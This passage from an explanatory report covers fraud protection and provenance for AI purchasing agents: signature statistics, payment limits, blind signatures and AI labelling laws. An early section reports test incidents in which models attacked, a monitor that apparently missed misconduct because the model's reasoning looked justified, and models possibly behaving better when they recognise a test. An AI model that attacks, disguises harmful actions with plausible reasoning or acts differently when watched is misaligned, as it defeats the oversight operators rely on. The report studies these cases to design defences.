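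For the sensor purchase, the buyer's payment software could refuse any new bank account until an employee has phoned the supplier. The buyer could also withhold its maximum budget from the agent that reads suppliers' messages, so that the agent can't reveal it.

Rules fail when they don't detect the action they are meant to block. Nguyen and Husain's rule against duplicate processing checked for a transaction number, which some models left out, and 25% of attempts to process a transaction twice got through. A limit in the payment system is harder to avoid because every payment has to pass through that system.

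Operators also need to monitor what agents do. AISI's general security monitoring detected the July attack only after the fact, so the institute is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. A monitor shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. In the replays, models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. A monitor that compares actions with the limits of the task is harder to mislead, though like any detector it will make mistakes.

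Some suspicious actions are better flagged than blocked. Nguyen and Husain's log flags any request that reads private data from two offices so that a person can review it. Blocking all such requests would also stop legitimate ones that look the same.

Finally, a buyer can ask for test results tied to the hash of a model's weights. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work on "attestable audits", which use a TEE to prove that the model a person is talking to has passed a particular set of tests. The results should also list the agent's instructions and tools, because changing these can change its behaviour without changing the hash.

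Even a long series of clean tests leaves some risk. By the formula for random checks, an agent that completes 299 runs without misconduct could still have a true misconduct rate of almost 1%, at 95% confidence. It could then misbehave up to about 100 times in 10,000 similar messages.

The agent may also behave better during tests than in real use. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test, so a buyer should keep its spending limits even for a model with a perfect score.

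## Content and agents that arrive without proof

Many honest suppliers will keep sending unsigned offers for years, because their software can't sign them or nobody has set up signing. The buyer's agent should base its suspicion of an unsigned offer mostly on how many honest senders sign.

### How much a missing signature tells the buyer

Let *f* be the share of all offers that are fraudulent, and *s* the share of honest senders who sign. Assume for now that fraudsters never sign. Unsigned offers then come from two groups: fraudsters, who send a share *f* of all offers, and honest senders who don't sign, who send a share (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). The chance that an unsigned offer is fake is the first share divided by the sum of both:

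P(fake | unsigned) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 offers, of which 1% are fraudulent.

| Honest senders who sign | Fake unsigned offers | Honest unsigned offers | Chance that an unsigned offer is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 50% | 100 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 90% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The number of fakes is the same in every row, so the chance rises only because honest senders leave the unsigned group. Most of the rise comes once nearly all of them sign. A buyer that refuses every unsigned offer turns away about 50 honest suppliers for each fraudster if half of honest suppliers sign, and about one if 99% do.

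The buyer can also apply the formula to a single sender. Suppose a supplier has signed all of its last 500 offers, and an unsigned one now arrives in its name. If the supplier forgets to sign only one offer in 1,000, the chance that this one is fake is about 91%, even if few other companies sign anything. In email, a standard called DMARC lets the owner of a domain ask mail servers to reject messages in its name that fail authentication. An agent's operator could publish the same kind of request.

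### When fraudsters sign too

A fraudster can sign with a stolen key, or set up a company and get a certificate for it. If a share *k* of fraudulent offers is signed, the formula becomes

P(fake | unsigned) = *f*(1 − *k*) / (*f*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)),

and signed offers are no longer free of fraud:

P(fake | signed) = *fk* / (*fk* + (1 − *f*)*s*).

If 1% of offers are fraudulent and 90% of honest senders sign, the results are as follows.

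| Fraudulent offers that are signed | Chance that an unsigned offer is fake | Chance that a signed offer is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% | 0% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

A buyer learns nothing from a signature if fraudsters sign as often as honest senders, and if fraudsters sign more often, unsigned offers are safer. This could happen, because a buyer that refuses unsigned offers gives every fraudster a reason to buy a $10 domain and sign.

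The supplier can revoke a stolen key, but a fraudster's own certificate correctly names the fraudster's company, so no one has a reason to revoke it until a victim complains. The buyer should therefore consider how hard a signature was to get. Signing as a company that the manufacturer has bought from for years is much harder for a fraudster than signing as the owner of a new domain, which almost anyone can do.

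### Four choices for two orders

The buyer's agent can refuse an unsigned offer, accept it with limits, ask for more evidence, or run a detector. The best choice depends on how much money is at stake.

Suppose an unknown supplier sends an unsigned offer, and the best signed offer costs 5% more. The small order is for five sensors and totals $482, and the large one is for 500 and totals $48,193. Both require a 10% deposit, which the buyer loses if the offer is fake. To limit its risk, the buyer can insist on paying after delivery, but the supplier then charges 2% more. To get more evidence, the buyer can phone the supplier, which costs $20 and exposes 90% of fakes. The detector is free and has the error rates of the best model in Yu and colleagues' test, which caught 60% of fake photos and flagged 1.6% of real ones.

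The table gives the buyer's average gain or loss compared with refusing, if 1% of all offers are fraudulent and no fraudster signs.

| Choice | Small order, 90% sign | Large order, 90% sign | Small order, 99% sign | Large order, 99% sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and pay the deposit | $17 | $1,746 | −$12 | −$1,223 |
| Pay only after delivery | $13 | $1,313 | $7 | $719 |
| Phone first | $1 | $2,124 | −$10 | $937 |
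| Accept unless the detector flags the photo | $20 | $1,977 | $2 | $211 |

The phone call is the best choice for the large order, whether 90% or 99% of honest suppliers sign. For the small order, the call costs almost as much as the buyer could save, so the buyer does better with the detector when 90% sign and with payment after delivery when 99% sign.

Signatures also make the detector more useful. If the buyer ran it on all 10,000 offers, only about 27% of its alarms would be correct. If 90% of honest suppliers signed and the buyer checked only unsigned offers, about 79% would be correct, because fakes are more common in that group. This assumes every fraudulent offer contains a fake photo, since a fraudster who copies a real photo gets past the detector.

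Refusing the unsigned offer is never the best choice in this example, but the example leaves out some problems. A supplier may be unwilling to ship $48,193 worth of sensors to a stranger without a deposit, and a buyer who accepts a fake offer can lose weeks of production even without losing money. If a signed offer is nearly as cheap, refusing the unsigned one is reasonable.

Instead of phoning, the buyer's agent can send a random code to the contact address on the supplier's website and ask the sender of the offer to return it. This takes almost no effort, and a correct reply shows that the sender can read the supplier's mail. The agent can also ask the supplier to sign the offer, since some suppliers can sign but don't do so by default.

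### Limits for agents that nobody can recognise

The buyer can see that an offer has no signature, but a web shop or public office may not know that it is dealing with an agent. In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, written for public services and established businesses, Loosemore plans for two futures. In the first, agents declare themselves, and the service can check who runs them and what their users have allowed. In the second, many agents work inside the customer's own browser or phone. The service receives the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the customer, so it has no reason to expect an agent's signature.

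Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person clicked. The briefing's diagram of checks for agents includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but that rule would not be enough, because an agent that a shop turns away for lack of a signature could log in through the customer's browser instead. Strict checks on declared agents might also encourage operators to hide theirs.

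For this reason, Loosemore pairs the checks with limits on any action that has serious consequences, whoever seems to be performing it. For example, a shop could let any logged-in customer order goods for up to $500, but ask for a fresh confirmation before sending them to a new address. The shop wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with a person, a signed agent or a disguised one. But if an agent controls the customer's phone, it might confirm the order itself, so the shop should also allow time to cancel.

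It isn't clear how soon services will need all this. Visits to US shops from generative AI services rose by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but Loosemore notes that they started from a tiny number and most came from people doing research. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Proof of identity wouldn't reduce that workload, because the objections came from real people with a right to object. Loosemore also doesn't know whether the approach used for payments will work for benefits, health or housing.

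### Who gets shut out

A rule against unsigned offers affects some honest senders more than others. Suppose that 8,900 of the 9,900 honest offers come from large companies, which sign 99% of their offers, and 1,000 come from small workshops, which sign 10%. Overall, honest senders still sign 90% of their offers, as in the earlier example. A buyer that refuses unsigned offers loses 89 honest offers from large companies and 900 from workshops.

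Expecting signatures only from large companies may seem fairer, but it brings workshops under suspicion because they are easy to imitate. If the 100 fraudsters imitated both groups in proportion to their size, only about 1% of unsigned workshop offers would be fake. Once the fraudsters learn of the exception, they will all pose as workshops, and the share rises to 10%. Buyers can protect themselves without excluding workshops by paying after delivery, though this is hard on a workshop that needs the deposit to buy materials.

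Small operators may also need several credentials. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the products that issue and verify agent identities use incompatible formats and roots of trust. A large supplier can pay someone to maintain certificates for three different customers, but a workshop may have to choose one. Otsuka and colleagues also see the risk of a "two-tiered web" in the OpenID Foundation's work on agents. In such a web, agents with recognised credentials could use services that reject all others.

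A witness can't repeat an event to film it with a camera that signs its recordings. Someone who films an accident on an old phone has no signed history to offer, and the driver at fault can use its absence to challenge the video. Young and colleagues want companies to agree on how they display provenance and to teach the public about it, partly so that people don't dismiss genuine recordings that lack it. An insurer's agent could ask the witness for the original file and look for other recordings of the same accident, evidence it would miss if it automatically rejected every unsigned video.

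People who run open-weight models on their own computers can prove who they are by registering a domain and signing their agent's messages, like anyone else. But they can hardly prove which model they use, because most home computers can't produce hardware evidence for a large model. Even with suitable hardware, the owner has the physical access an attacker needs to extract the attestation key. A buyer that insists on proof of the model therefore excludes almost everyone who doesn't rent servers from a large cloud company. In the sensor purchase, the buyer would gain little by insisting on it, because it mainly needs to know which company to hold responsible.

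### Who controls the proofs

The more buyers insist on proof, the more power its issuers have. A certification authority that revokes a supplier's certificate, whether by mistake or on a government's orders, could cut the supplier off from all its customers within hours. Chip makers decide which processors can produce accepted attestation reports, and they can charge more for those processors. A company that filters traffic for thousands of websites could exclude an agent from all of them at once.

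A standard can concentrate power even when nobody has to use it. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content calls for signed metadata without naming a format. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, finds that only C2PA meets the code's criteria. Companies that choose C2PA then depend on its list of trusted authorities and its product certification programme.

One answer is to accept several roots of trust, so that a supplier refused by one authority can go to another. This makes exclusion less likely but impersonation easier, because any of the authorities could certify an impostor. If the buyer accepts ten authorities and each independently has a 1% chance of certifying an impostor in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Public logs of certificates would help the real supplier notice a certificate issued to an impostor. Chip makers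 are harder to replace than authorities, because a supplier can get a new certificate in minutes but has to buy or rent different servers to change chip maker.

Free certificates help small operators, but fraudsters can get them too. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, already issues them for websites to anyone who can show control of a domain. In the formula, free certificates raise both *s* and *k*, so they bring in more honest senders but make a signature weaker evidence of honesty.

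Anonymous credentials could protect witnesses who are afraid to give their names. The issuer checks a person once and then signs tokens without seeing them. The RSA keys from the price offer (*n* = 55, *e* = 3, *d* = 27) can show how this works. Suppose a witness wants a signature on the token 13:

1. The witness picks a secret number, here 2, and raises it to the power 3, which gives 8. Multiplying the token by 8 gives 104, and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 49. The witness sends 49 to the issuer.
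2. The issuer signs 49 with its private number, 27. The result is 14.
3. The witness divides 14 by the secret number and gets 7, which is a valid signature on 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13.

An insurer later sees only the token 13 and the signature 7, while the issuer has seen only 49 and 14. Even if the two compare records, they can't tell which person used the token. The insurer keeps a list of used tokens so nobody can use one twice. If the issuer gives each person 20 tokens a month, one person can't pose as a thousand witnesses.

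The token still proves only that the issuer has checked some person, not that the video is real. It is also unsuitable for a supplier who asks for a deposit, because the buyer then needs to know whom to sue.

### What the labelling laws require

Governments have started to require marks on AI-generated content, which gives companies a reason to build signing into their products. These marks are meant to help people recognise AI content, but they don't show a buyer that an offer is genuine. Fraudsters can also avoid or remove them, so a photo without a mark may still be AI-generated.

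Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems but barely delayed the marking requirement. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so the requirement now covers both old and new systems.

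The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the voluntary code add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

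The code requires signatories to keep their signing keys secret, except where that is impossible, such as when the AI system runs on a user's own computer. The user could copy the key and sign other files with it, so a relying party should give such signatures less weight. Open-source systems must also mark their output. But this duty doesn't apply to an open-source model released without the rest of the system, so someone who downloads only the weights may get a model that doesn't mark its output.

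Messages between agents are largely exempt from marking. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code, an agent's web requests, and output that passes only between machines and that no person sees. They give agent-to-agent communication as an example of such output. If the two agents negotiate the sensor price between themselves, neither has to mark its messages. A summary that the purchasing agent writes may need a mark if a manager later reads it, unless one of the exceptions for business and industrial uses applies.

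The rules are stricter when an agent deals with people. Under the guidelines, a purchasing agent that writes to a salesperson must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. A provider that can't tell whether its agent will deal with people must design it to make these disclosures whenever such contact is reasonably likely. As Conventus Law noted about the draft guidelines, this goes beyond the wording of the AI Act, which doesn't use the word "agent". The guidelines aren't binding, and an agent can meet them with a statement, without proof. A fraudster's agent can therefore comply in form while naming a company it has no connection to.

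California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after the California Legislature delayed it from January. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that recognises images, video and audio made by those systems. The requirement doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to most of what agents write to each other.

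Two later stages of the Californian law could make signed histories more common. From January 2027, large online platforms must check whether content carries provenance data in a widely adopted format. From January 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer users the option of hidden provenance data. This would eventually help witnesses, but it covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from that date, and users can leave the option off. National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) still listed this schedule in July.

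Since September 2025, China's labelling measures have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The measures are aimed at services for the public. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that complies with the EU's transparency rules may still violate China's labelling rules, so a supplier selling in both markets has to check both sets of rules.

None of these laws requires the supplier's agent to sign a price offer. A manufacturer that wants signed offers has to ask for them in its contracts or refuse to pay deposits without them.
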